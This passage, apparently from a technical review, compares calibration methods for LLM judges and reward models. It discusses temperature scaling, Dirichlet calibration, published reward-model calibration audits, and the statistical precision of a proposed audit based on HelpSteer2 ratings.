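| Linear map | 0.393 | 0.214 | 0.453 | 0.253 |
| Dirichlet | 0.377 | 0.209 | 0.448 | 0.214 |

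On ChaosNLI, a single temperature did almost as well as Dirichlet calibration, so the judge's main fault there was overconfidence. For the consistency of summaries, temperature scaling lowered the distance between the judge's reports and the human ratings from 0.772 to 0.622, but Dirichlet calibration lowered it to 0.209. A report that gave every rating 20% would be 0.65 from a unanimous panel, so the fitted temperature probably made the reports almost uniform because the judge had put its highest probability on the wrong rating, which Dirichlet calibration could correct.

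These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and the Jensen–Shannon distance favours overconfident reports when there are only three raters. The large differences are probably real, but the differences of about 0.02 on HelpSteer2 are too small to rank the methods.

Corrections can also use information about the response. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a statistical model of how a judge's ratings differ from people's, with optional terms for possible causes of the difference. It finds that the corrected probabilities have lower cross-entropy on human labels, even without these terms. The method suits judges that a developer can query but not retrain.

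### Audits of reward models

Published audits of reward models mostly check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, rather than whether it predicts how people's judgments would split. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, where each prompt has four candidate responses. It converted the four rewards into probabilities and compared the highest probability with how often that response was correct. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but calibration correlated imperfectly with the leaderboard score.

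*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closer, because its models output probabilities for ordered ratings. The calibration error of the 32-billion-parameter language model fell from 26.72% to 10.62% after training as a reward model, and to 5.18% with a further training method. But the test merged the ratings into bad, normal and good, and compared them with one verified label per response. If 60% of people would call a response good and 40% bad, this test would penalise a model for reporting that split, as would a test against the majority label.

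*WildReward* reports a calibration error of 2.76% for a reward model trained on ordered user feedback. This is the error in predicting which of two responses is better, after fitting a two-parameter curve to the score differences on half of the test data. The result shows that the difference between two scores can be a good measure of confidence in which response is better, but it does not test the probabilities of the individual ratings.

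No published audit appears to have drawn reliability diagrams at each rating threshold for a distributional reward model. The individual HelpSteer2 ratings would be enough for such an audit. If a model gave each of 300 responses about a 30% chance of being rated 1 or 2, the observed frequency of those ratings would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points with one rating per response. With three ratings per response, the standard error would be between 1.5 and 2.6 points, depending on how similar the ratings of the same response are. This would easily be precise enough to detect a model that assigns almost no probability to a rating of 1 when 15% of ratings are 1s.
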